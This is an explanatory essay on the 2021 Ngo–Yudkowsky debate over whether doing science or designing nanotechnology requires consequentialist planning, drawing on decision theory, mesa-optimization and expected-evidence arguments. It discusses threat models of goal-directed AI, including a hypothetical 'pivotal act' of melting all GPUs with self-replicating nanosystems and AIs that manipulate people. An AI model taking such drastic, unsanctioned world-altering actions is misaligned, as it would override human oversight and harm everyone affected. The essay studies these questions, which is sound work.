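# Does designing nanotechnology or doing science require consequentialist planning?

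## Where the question comes from

In discussions of artificial intelligence, consequentialist planning means predicting what each available step would lead to and choosing the step with the best predicted result. The term doesn't refer to consequentialism, the ethical theory. People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their makers intend, disagree about whether an AI could do original science or design advanced nanotechnology without planning this way. They care because a machine that plans by results seems harder to keep safe than one that only recognises patterns or answers questions.

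The question in its present wording goes back to chatroom conversations from late 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued with Richard Ngo, a researcher then working on AI governance. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. MIRI lists four parts of this argument: 5–12 September on how difficult alignment is, 14 September on gains in AI capability, 25 September on Ngo's own view, and 4 October on scientific reasoning. Other researchers also debated Yudkowsky in the series, and the last conversation, between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, took place in November. MIRI published the logs with little editing, and the October log came out in February 2022.

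Yudkowsky later added a note to the first log asking readers not to report any one of his points as his main point, because what he stressed depended on where the other person was stuck. The request is relevant here because his remarks on science and nanotechnology are spread over several weeks of chat.

### A brilliant tool with few aims of its own

When Ngo and Yudkowsky began their discussion on 5 September, Ngo granted that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very difficult. But he hoped that an AI trained mostly to predict and to answer questions might first come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining "significantly less agentic", by which he roughly meant lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Human ancestors spent their days surviving and competing, and were never selected for doing physics. Ngo inferred that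 it should be a good deal easier to train a machine to Einstein's level in science than to the same level in taking over the world. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting language model of 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little agency.

He also considered an intermediate case, in which developers train a system on experiments that last a few hours or days. The system might become very good at finding patterns in the data but still lose track of what it was doing when run for a month, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory.

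Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars very well also makes it able to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thought that science and steering the world had far more in common than Ngo supposed. He noted that humans have a visual cortex but no special cortex for designing cars, and they design cars anyway. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an undated page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case from genetics: more or less the same genes that let human brains chip handaxes also let them invent nuclear reactors.

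The human case shows that one set of abilities can serve both purposes. It is weaker evidence that science always requires those abilities, because evolution never selected a creature for science alone, and a company training a neural network might come much closer to doing that.

If Ngo is right, people could have a superb research tool for some time before anyone has a machine with goals of its own. They could use it for medicine, materials or alignment research. If Yudkowsky is right, the ability that makes the tool useful also makes it dangerous, so alignment would have to be solved before anyone could safely switch on the machine that Ngo hoped would help solve it. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be a period of roughly human-level AI, but he expected it to last less than five years.

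Neither man held the extreme version of his view. Yudkowsky distinguished shallow cognition, which recombines a great many memorised patterns, from deep cognition, which uses general methods that carry over to unfamiliar problems. He thought a shallow system with an enormous memory and a long search might prove a theorem only mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that. He considered science harder, partly because a scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world and experiments to tell them apart. He also reminded Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little" in principle, and that much of his concern was with what happens first, using methods somewhat like current machine learning. So the dispute was largely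 about which kind of machine people are likely to build first.

### Pivotal acts and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky also objected to Ngo's hopeful scenario because a safe tool is of little help unless it can do something big enough. He told Ngo that he could build a very safe rock, but a rock could not save the world. He expected that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability) existed, only a few groups would have it for, at best, between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would run it at a level that destroys the world. Somebody would have to prevent this during the interval, through a feat he called a pivotal act.

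His stock example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the processors on which companies train and run large AI systems. He immediately added that he had no plan to do this. The example illustrated how much power a pivotal act would take and how far outside ordinary politics it would fall. In a later essay on MIRI's website, he changed the example to "burn all GPUs", called it "a mild overestimate" of the power required, and repeated that he did not advocate it. He had an easier act in mind but declined to name it. This leaves a gap in the argument, because outsiders can't check whether the unnamed act would take anything like the cognition needed for nanotechnology.

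Ngo's own candidate for a pivotal act was to make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because an AI doing alignment research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, while an AI building nanosystems could avoid both. Ngo complained that the framing of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default".

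A reader can agree with Ngo on that complaint and still want to know whether science needs planning. Soares separated the two issues at the end of the October conversation. The first disagreement was about whether "deep generality" is a good concept and whether it quickly takes AI systems from harmless to frightening. The second was about how easily people could end the period of danger through politics, or with unfrightening AI alone. The discussion below concerns the first.

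In this debate, nanotechnology means machinery built molecule by molecule, with each atom placed where the designer intended, and factories made of such machinery that could make other products with the same precision. It does not mean nanoparticles like those in sunscreen. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed it technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). When Ngo asked what the finished intellectual product would look like, Yudkowsky named *Nanosystems*, "but, like, the real thing", allowing for whatever Drexler had failed to foresee.

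Drexler has since distanced his work from the popular stories about it. In a comment on the website of the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology*, he wrote that nothing in *Nanosystems* or in later concepts of molecular manufacturing even superficially resembles a "nanobug". Yudkowsky's GPU-melting swarm seems closer to the popular stories than to Drexler's factories. His example combines two jobs, designing the machinery and releasing it into a complicated world. Yudkowsky said that the open world would add "tons and tons" of alignment work. The claim about planning concerns only the design job, so the difficulty of releasing the swarm can't be used to support it.

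Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology partly because, in his view, there is fairly detailed analysis of what it could physically achieve, so he did not have to appeal to unknown science. It is also well beyond what people can do now, so an AI could not succeed by repeating a solution that somebody had already written down.

The reason most relevant to planning is how developers train AI. Current methods improve a system over a vast number of attempts. Nobody could make a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky thought that simulating them would take far too much computation. A system that succeeded would therefore have to apply abilities it had learned elsewhere, which is what he means by depth. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on 4 October that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would do only a small part of the work. According to Yudkowsky, it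 lacks both the new concepts the field would need and any machinery for inventing them.

### The exercise and the reader's answer

In the same October conversation, Ngo asked which cognitive steps inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky gave a short list, including new ways to represent a question and plans for answering it, and said he hoped the list would be useless to AI developers. Ngo found that walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's position more compelling, but he could not tell how much of the effect came from a general feeling that "intelligence is magic".

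Yudkowsky then asked Ngo how he thought his beliefs would shift if he had "any detailed model of intelligence". He suggested that Ngo try to imagine "a particular wrong model of intelligence" and consider how its implications would differ, though he was "not sure this is a useful exercise".

Ngo replied with two pictures of scientific discovery. In the first, discovery takes effort and is strongly goal-directed, both when scientists choose hypotheses and when they test them. In the second, it depends on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' later effects on the world. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second false. Ngo thought the first was probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but he was unsure how much of that was because humans have been optimised so little for science. Soon afterwards they turned to governance.

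A reader who came across the exchange tried the exercise and commented that a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast transition from the first AGI to systems that could save or destroy the world, now seemed relatively more plausible. The reader also concluded that "designing nano-tech or doing science definitely involves Consequentialism", capitalizing the word as Yudkowsky had just done when he wrote of "shards of Consequentialism" at work in human scientists.

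The reader gave a conclusion in one sentence, without describing the model of intelligence they imagined or explaining how it led to that conclusion. By writing "definitely", the reader also made a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made that day. He had considered a system that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, and he told Ngo that he could not absolutely rule it out, though it would surprise him a great deal. Checking the reader's claim requires reconstructing the argument from the conversations.

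### The argument in four steps

A fair reconstruction runs like this:

1. Learning how intelligence works in detail, from more or less any model, would move a person towards the view that science and planning draw on the same machinery.
2. Problems that are hard enough force whoever solves them to search over outcomes, that is, to consider many possible courses of action and keep the ones whose predicted results score well.
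3. Doing science and designing nanotechnology are problems of that kind.
4. A system that can solve them this way is close to being a system that pursues goals of its own.

The reader's sentence combines the claim about hard problems with the claim that science and nanotechnology are among them. Yudkowsky described the search involved as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output", which MIRI quotes in its list of the debates. His wording was deliberately abstract. He said that people kept proposing slightly altered versions of the same process and believing they were proposing something different.

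The argument doesn't depend on the claim about detailed models, which describes a way of coming to believe it. If somebody showed directly that hard problems require a search over outcomes, nobody would need to imagine a model of intelligence first. Imagining one could also lead everyone who tries it to the same wrong conclusion, if the models that people find easy to imagine share a mistake.

Most of the safety worry depends on the final step. A chess program searches over outcomes very thoroughly, and nobody supposes that it wants anything outside the game. Perhaps an AI could plan a whole programme of research in the same way, describing what a laboratory should do next and leaving others to do it. In that case the reader's comment would be correct and Ngo could still have his tool. He could also have it if the final step were true but science needed much less search than Yudkowsky believes.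 Yudkowsky's pessimism about research tools requires both the final step and his claim about search to be true, at least for the systems people are likely to build first.

In September Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a system could have just a little of the relevant ability. Ngo thought that reasoning about how to affect the world comes in degrees, that good science needs much less of it than running a company does, and that the choice of training data might determine how much a system ends up with. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the facilities a system needs to have any at all. He said that asking for one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be asking for nearly as much as asking for a hundred million.

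## What consequentialist planning is, and what "necessary" could mean

Whether the reader's sentence is true depends on what "Consequentialism" refers to and how strongly "definitely involves" is meant. The sentence could be read as a claim nobody could sensibly deny, or as one that is much harder to establish but would be among the most important facts about AI if true.

### Choosing by predicted results

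The strictest version comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A chooser can take various actions, and each action *a* might lead to various outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the chooser takes that action. U(*o*), the outcome's utility, is a number for how good it would be. The rule is to take the action for which this sum, over all the possible outcomes, is largest:

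Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a traveller can go to the airport by train or by taxi. The train gets her there in time for her plane with probability 0.9 and the taxi with probability 0.97. She values catching the plane at 100 and missing it at 0, and the taxi fare subtracts 10 whether or not she catches it. The train's expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The taxi's is 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × (−10) = 87, so she takes the train.

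On another day she is flying to her sister's wedding, and missing the plane would be worth −100. Now the train scores 80 and the taxi 84, so she takes the taxi. Her choice changes even though she ranks the four possible outcomes in the same order on both days. *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, points out that this is why a consistent chooser who is unsure what will happen needs utilities as well as a ranking. The page notes that choosing this way requires an ability to forecast outcomes and a preference among them. The traveller can also work backwards, from being on the plane to being at the airport to booking a taxi, which programmers call backward chaining.

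In his first conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gives a looser version without the probabilities. Each of many possible inputs leads to a result, and each result has a score. The problem is to find an input whose result scores high. For the traveller, the inputs are ways of leaving the house, the results are where she is when the plane takes off, and the score is how much she likes being there.

This version doesn't require the step from input to result to happen in anybody's head. It covers the traveller who imagines both journeys. On a natural reading, it also covers a commuter who has tried both routes on many mornings and kept to the one that worked. For him, the step from choice to result happened on the real streets. The looser version therefore covers far more than the formula does, which makes it harder to say what would count against it. Yudkowsky did name something that would, telling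 Ngo that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if problems he took to be searches of this kind turned out to be something else.

### Four things the word can mean

Yudkowsky wanted a broad notion of consequentialism. He compared people who think their own AI design falls outside it to an inventor who thinks that thermodynamics applies only to the engines in textbooks. He said that humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, but that what they do works to the extent that the fragments add up to something like actual consequentialism. A person can find food in different environments, so something inside them must in effect be finding the movements that end in food.

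Ngo thought that this put too much weight on "one very high-level abstraction", and that Yudkowsky had made the same mistake in an earlier debate about AI systems improving themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this might be how it feels not to grasp an abstraction. Neither remark gets an outsider very far. It helps more to separate what the two of them were using the word for:

- An output can steer events if somebody follows it. Soares summarised this meaning as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a plan for a startup that succeeds virtually every time somebody carries it out. Such a plan must include ways to notice and answer competitors, whoever or whatever wrote it.
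- A process can predict the results of several options and compare them. This is consequentialist planning in the strict sense.
- A trained habit can lead to good results because past success and failure shaped it, although nothing compares alternatives at the moment of use.
- A goal-directed system chooses its own actions, in the situation it is actually in, in order to bring about some result. Ngo preferred to keep the word for this. A machine that only described plans for situations it was given would, on his usage, do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

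These differ in the cases that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed, and most sharply in an imaginary one. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an "Outcome Pump", a device with no mind that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user sets it to reset unless a coin lands heads, the user will see heads. The user can also adjust the odds. If the pump resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1. In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user sets the pump to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the building's centre.

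Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much of human values a safe wish would have to include, and in May 2024 he added a note stressing that the example isn't about AI. In the conversation with Ngo, he used a similar machine for a different purpose. He had told people to picture a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues only more paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but it would still be dangerous, because which outputs lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world.

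The pump shows that steering and thinking are different things, but not that a real machine could steer powerfully without thinking, since the pump gets its information about results from the future. Anything without a time machine has to either try actions to find out their results or predict them.

Cats mostly learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky called the whole cat "a baby consequentialist", because it ends up with the mouse even when its surroundings change. But as far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans that range across many domains. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and the cat uses the adjusted patterns next time. The patterns all serve to catch the mouse because past attempts shaped them, and someone looking for a part of the brain that is searching at that moment might not find one. Yudkowsky added that humans do more explicit searching, which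 is part of why they have spaceships and cats don't. This matters for science because it suggests that there are things habits alone can't achieve.

Ngo gave the visual cortex as an example of impressive cognition that recognises patterns without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that the visual cortex either searches very little or runs only small searches confined to vision. He also noted that no animal is only a visual cortex. He suspected that, further along, the brain searches for possible causes of the current image and scores them by plausibility. Such a search selects a belief about what is there rather than an action by its effects, so a system could do a lot of this without any consequentialist planning.

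Natural selection works on results that have already happened. Arbital calls it "pseudoconsequentialist", along with a rat that has learned a maze and a program that learns the video game Pong by repeating whatever won last time. All three behave as though the future were guiding them, but only while the environment stays the same. For example, human genes went on favouring what had led to offspring in the ancestral environment, even after people invented birth control.

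Ngo gave the example of writing a poem line by line. He said he might look only a few words ahead and explicitly consider only a couple of possibilities, yet still end up with a long and highly polished work, and he asked whether this was a central case of planning. Yudkowsky answered that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it proceeds. That left Ngo's question partly open. A practised poet may write a good line out of habit or choose it because it sets up a rhyme, and the text would be the same either way. Researchers have since tested for this difference inside a language model.

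A chess engine that looks many moves ahead chooses a move by comparing what each option and the opponent's replies would lead to, so Arbital counts it as a consequentialist within a narrow domain. People can plan across domains, for example by playing a chess move to win a tournament, using the prize money to rent a car, and driving it to buy a carton of milk.

| Case | Output would steer events | Compares predicted results | Habit shaped by past success | Acts for its own goals |
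|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat catching a mouse | Yes | Little, on Yudkowsky's account | Yes | Yes |
| Visual cortex | Not on its own | At most, compares guesses about what it is seeing | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Yes, over generations | No, it works on actual results | It creates such habits | No |
| Poem written line by line | Only towards a finished poem | A few words ahead | Probably a good deal | The poet does |
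| Outcome pump | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Within the game | Yes | In part, if it learned to judge positions | Only within the game |

The cat pursues its own ends in the real world with little visible comparison of plans, while the chess engine compares vast numbers of plans but pursues nothing beyond the board. So we can't tell whether a system has goals in the world just by checking whether it compares results.

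### Where the search takes place

After raising the poem, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky would also count a footballer dribbling a ball down the field as searching. He was thinking of the distinction Abram Demski draws in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on the Alignment Forum.

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. On this definition, behaviour alone never makes something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in very well because people designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define",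 and he mentioned an alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

Demski thought Hubinger and his colleagues had covered selection but not control. A selection process tries a candidate, gets a score for it and tries another, and only the final choice counts. A computer program might improve a design this way, going through thousands of bad versions that nobody has to use. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path and adjusts it using sensor readings, and each adjustment affects what it can do next. The missile might have a simple model of where its target is and still steer by a formula, without considering alternative paths, though Demski wasn't sure how actual missiles work. Plants manage complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent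 internal representation of a target.

A chess program is a controller from the outside, because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it picks each move by searching through many imaginary ones. Demski wrote that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But Demski also thought that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that stage, so a developer who found no search inside a system couldn't conclude from that alone that it was safe.

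Selection can also happen outside the controller, as when evolution selected the cat. Training a neural network involves repeatedly calculating which small adjustments should reduce its errors and then making them, and Demski counts this as selection too. The finished network may then respond in one pass, without comparing options. If science requires a search, the search may have to happen while the system is doing the science, or it may be enough for it to have happened in training. A search done in training is most useful when the new problem resembles the old ones.

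The resources needed to check each candidate also matter, as Demski noted. If a check takes almost none, a system can check every candidate. The more resources each check takes, the fewer the system can run, and at the extreme it has to produce one answer without checking it. Building a nanofactory is close to that extreme. A designer could instead search inside a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the world responds to actions, but the search would be only as good as the model. Demski also noted that when checks take a lot of resources, it can be worth planning which one would reveal the most. Scientists face much the same problem when they choose an experiment.

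He didn't claim to have a sharp boundary between selection and control. He considered defining selection as the case where only the end result matters and control as the case where every step counts, but natural selection seemed to be a counterexample, because it runs on live animals whose lives all count. He also wondered whether selection and control might be two ways to analyse the same system, and ended "still somewhat confused". The distinction helps in asking where a search takes place, but it's too blurry to prove that the search must happen in any particular place.

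### How strong a claim is "necessary"?

A machine with an enormous table listing the best move for every position could play perfect chess just by looking up its moves. So the claim that strong chess requires looking ahead is false if "requires" means that no possible machine could do otherwise.

Nobody could build a table that fixes a move for every chess position in advance, because there are far too many positions. Yudkowsky uses chess in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as an example of something people can't program this way. A more modest claim would therefore be that no machine with realistic computing power could play strong chess without looking ahead. This could be true even though the table is possible in principle.

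The claim could also be a historical one, that the first strong chess machines people build will look ahead, whether or not a cleverer design could play well without looking ahead. This claim depends on the methods people use, so better methods could make it false.

Yudkowsky's claim about AI is of the historical kind. On 8 September, Ngo summarised Yudkowsky's position as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general and flexible way. Yudkowsky objected, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said that the first AGI within reach of our technology is liable to work in certain easier and simpler ways. Ngo accepted the correction. Yudkowsky then applied the point to his example of red and blue cars, saying that a system that can drive only the red ones is possible in principle, but that training is unlikely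 to produce one first.

Two days later, Yudkowsky made similar corrections to Ngo's written summary. Where Ngo had written that the search process "is so general", Yudkowsky wanted "is by default". He replaced "it'll be very hard to" constrain the search with "I don't currently see how to". Ngo had also described him as claiming that no training regime would keep an AI thinking almost entirely about the task rather than about manipulating people. Yudkowsky narrowed this to the regimes that developers come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroys the world. Soares suggested that Ngo say explicitly that Yudkowsky doesn't think safe designs are impossible, only that they don't happen by default and would take a worrying amount of time to learn to build.

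His argument about rules came closer to the claim about computing power. He told Ngo that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A rulebook that achieved the goal without searching would, he said, need a "physically unmanageable" number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that". This is a good argument against literal rulebooks but a weaker one against neural networks, which don't store a separate rule for every situation and often respond sensibly to situations somewhat different from those in training. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky is about how far that ability extends.

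A similar worry about timing appears on Arbital, which raises the possibility that nobody can get a sufficiently advanced AI "sufficiently early" unless the AI chooses things, such as which thoughts to think, by their expected results. The page adds that attempts to build useful AI without consequentialism aren't automatically doomed.

Yudkowsky also described a lucky outcome that he didn't expect but couldn't rule out. Training might combine a vast number of shallow patterns into "a consequentialist nanoengineer that only does nanosystems" and never learns enough about the wider world to take account of the humans in it. In his description, this system is still consequentialist but lacks generality. So somebody could accept that designing nanotechnology requires consequentialist planning and still hope for a planner that knows only about nanotechnology.

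### Which versions are worth arguing about

If consequentialism is a property of the output, the claim that designing nanotechnology requires consequentialist planning is true of every possible system, because a working nanofactory design is a set of instructions that leads to a nanofactory. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about its plans, in the way the visual cortex can be about the objects it recognises. Yudkowsky said he was asking for "nonwet water". He told an imaginary listener who proposed plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes that the alternative was to lie on the ground twitching at random, and that anyone who would rather have the plan is already ranking outcomes. He's right, but this is true however the plan was produced, so it reveals nothing about the machinery that produced it. Soares drew a warning from it, that a plan strong enough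 to force events towards a narrow result is frightening whatever produced it, because its strength doesn't guarantee that the result is good.

The claim about trained habits is almost as easy to accept. Developers improve AI systems by rewarding success and correcting failure, so past results will have shaped the first AI scientist regardless of how it works internally.

A system could in principle design nanotechnology or do science without comparing predicted results or having goals of its own. It could use a gigantic lookup table or make lucky guesses, for example. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his own view does not hold for every possible system.

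That leaves claims about systems with realistic computing power and about the systems that people will build first. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether these systems must compare predicted results in order to do original science or design nanotechnology, or whether habits acquired in training could be enough. Evidence could change either one's mind. The reader's "definitely" is interesting only as an answer to this question, which a definition of consequentialism can't settle.

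For safety, the most important version is that the first systems able to do such work will also be goal-directed. If that's true, Ngo's brilliant tool with few aims of its own won't arrive in time to help. The claim about comparing results matters mainly because Yudkowsky thinks a small change would turn a machine that compares results on request into one that pursues them. It is easy to switch between these versions in an argument without noticing. A reader can agree that a working plan must lead to some outcome without agreeing that its author compared any alternatives, let alone that its author wants anything.

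## Would any detailed model of intelligence point the same way?

Yudkowsky asked Ngo how his beliefs would shift if he had any detailed model of intelligence. Yudkowsky expected almost any such model to make Ngo see science and the pursuit of goals as more closely related, because he thought that people who don't know how two abilities work tend to imagine them as more separate than they are. This is an odd argument because it concerns what people would believe if they knew more, and Yudkowsky offered it without explaining to Ngo how intelligence works.

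### The hands of a watch

Yudkowsky used a watch as an analogy for the idea. Someone who sees only the dial might think the minute hand and second hand are unrelated and happen to move at different speeds. If she opens the back, she finds that one battery and one timing mechanism drive both hands, and a few gears make their speeds differ.

Yudkowsky had been making the same point since his first conversation with Ngo, on 5 September. Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's estimates had "a predictable bias". He said that humans prove theorems with the same mental equipment they use to chip handaxes and deal with one another. He thought that anyone who understood this equipment would find it more plausible that an AI trained on theorems could go on to manipulate people. He agreed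 in a broad sense that a machine should be easier to train for science than for taking over the world, but said that Ngo would keep overestimating how much easier as long as he didn't know what the two tasks have in common.

Ngo suggested digging into what they do have in common. Yudkowsky said he'd had little luck explaining this to anyone. Three days later he compared it to teaching children that numbers can be added in any order. Some children see the general rule from a single sum, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He didn't know which exercises would teach an adult to recognise consequentialism everywhere he saw it.

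So Yudkowsky argued instead that people who don't know the truth about a subject can sometimes tell which way learning it would move them. In the Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation of 4 October, his example was a forecast of how much computation the first AGI would need, made by analogy with the human brain. We know a great deal about how bodies and computers use energy, so nobody is tempted to work out a computer's energy use from a body's. Yudkowsky thought the people making the forecast were "matching up an unknown key to an unknown lock", and that their analogy would look just as hopeless if they knew as much about how brains and AGIs use computation.

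Knowing more about the watch makes its hands look more connected, but knowing more about brains and computers makes their needs look less connected. So Yudkowsky can't rely on a general law that details reveal connections. He needs a reason to think that science and the pursuit of goals are connected in the way the watch's hands are.

He felt unable to give that reason in public. He said that publishing his theory of how to build an AGI would do the world a disservice if the theory was true, and that an argument based on it would be unsound if it was false. This explains why he suggested that Ngo imagine a *wrong* model of intelligence. The suggestion makes sense only if many wrong models have the feature he cared about in common with the right one, and people can check this by looking at several models.

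The watch analogy also leaves open the possibility of the tool Ngo hoped for, since many watches have no second hand. A shared mechanism makes a second hand easy to add, as with Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. But someone could accept everything Yudkowsky said about shared machinery and still think careful developers might leave a hand off.

### What a consistent person has to believe

The shortcut looks as if it breaks a rule of probability that Yudkowsky had himself explained years earlier. Someone who can tell in advance that learning more will raise her belief ought to have raised it already. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), he wrote that the belief a person expects to hold after seeing the evidence, averaged over the ways the evidence could turn out, must equal the belief she holds now. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, the rule is:

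P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

His illustration came from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. This breaks the rule, because if a good life makes guilt more likely, a bad life must make it less likely.

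But the rule constrains only the average, and people often misread it as ruling out any prediction of which way a belief will move. Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), gives the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise, but it will rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

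*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives a less lopsided case, which can be put in terms of a coin. An analyst thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that its chance of heads is some unknown number, with every value as likely as any other. After five heads in a row, the probability she assigns to the chance being unknown has risen from 0.5 to 16/19, or about 0.84. The sixth toss has a 0.80 probability of heads, which would raise that figure to about 0.90, and a 0.20 probability of tails, which would lower it to about 0.60. The weighted average of these two results is still 0.84, so she has no reason to change her belief now, even though she can be fairly confident that it will rise.

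The same holds when someone is choosing between whole models of how discovery works. Let H be the claim that the first AI systems able to do original science will have to choose their steps by comparing predicted results. Let M stand for a model that might turn out to be right. If the models cover all the possibilities and only one of them can be right, then:

P(H) = Σₘ P(M) × P(H | M)

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They belong to an imaginary person who is considering four models of discovery.

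| Model of discovery | Her probability that it is right | Her probability of H if it is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Blind variation and selection | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Trained prediction | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| Ideal decision-making | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| All four | 1.0 | | 0.645 |

If she stands by these numbers, she should believe H with probability 0.645. Suppose she says 0.4 instead. She should be willing to sell a ticket that pays $100 if H is true for $45, because she thinks it's worth only $40. But once she learned which model was right, she would value it at $95, $30, $50 or $100. Weighted by how likely she thinks each model is, those values average $64.50, so she expects to conclude, on average, that she sold the ticket for $19.50 too little.

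Yudkowsky's shortcut is consistent with the rule if it is meant to expose an inconsistency like hers. People make a similar mistake when they forecast when a new kitchen will be ready as though nothing will go wrong, although they would agree that something probably will. Hearing about any particular delay would lengthen their forecast, so it should be longer from the start. Carlsmith found an error of this sort in his own published report, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% confident that everything would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

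The rule doesn't determine which number to change. The imaginary person could raise her 0.4 to 0.645, or she could lower the 0.95 she gave H under heuristic search. She could also change how likely she thinks each model is. If she gave heuristic search 0.05, blind variation 0.6, trained prediction 0.35 and ideal decision-making 0, the average would be almost exactly 0.4, and she could keep her original answer. Changing only these weights to 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, in the same order, would raise the average to 0.85, more than twice as high.

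Whatever the weights, the average cannot fall below 0.3, the lowest figure in the third column. Someone who now gives H a probability of 0.2 would therefore raise it on learning that any one of the four models was right, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind. But someone at 0.4 would lower it to 0.3 on learning that blind variation was right. For her, it is false that any detailed model would point the same way, even though the average is above 0.4.

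A related limit applies to the reader who did the exercise and answered "definitely". Carlsmith notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that the probability they assign to a claim will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who starts at 0.4 can't consistently expect more than a 40% chance of ending up certain. A reader who expected nearly every model to lead to certainty should have been nearly certain before imagining any of them.

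It also matters whether the later belief deserves trust. Carlsmith describes a person with a fear of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't adopt that belief in advance. He usually trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self will have seen more evidence. Imagining a model of intelligence provides no such evidence. Metodiev and colleagues point out that if merely contemplating possible results gives an analyst a reason to change her beliefs, she must have specified her models badly or incompletely. So the exercise might have repaired the reader's beliefs, but it couldn't have taught the reader anything new about science.

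### When the details point the other way

Ngo gave an example where the details moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He used to be fairly persuaded by the argument that because human abilities grew very suddenly by the standards of evolution, AI abilities would too. After looking into how it happened in humans, he came to think that part of the cause was a sharp shift in culture, which would have no equivalent in AI training.

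Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages that human brains lack, such as that people can just run more of it. Ngo said he had found this argument less convincing too once he looked at the details, because it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computation while it was running. Yudkowsky answered that if a design has trouble using more computation, people are likely to invent a better one. He was right about that, as companies have since 2024 sold language models that do better when they use more computation to answer a question.

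But this exchange doesn't show that any detail would move Ngo the same way, because two details had already moved him the other way. Soares understood Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky to withdraw or clarify the claim. Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming to know how to make the abstract argument for exactly what Ngo cared about. This reasoning could repeat the mistake that Spee described, because the details don't test the claim if Yudkowsky can answer each unfavourable one with a favourable one and still count both as support.

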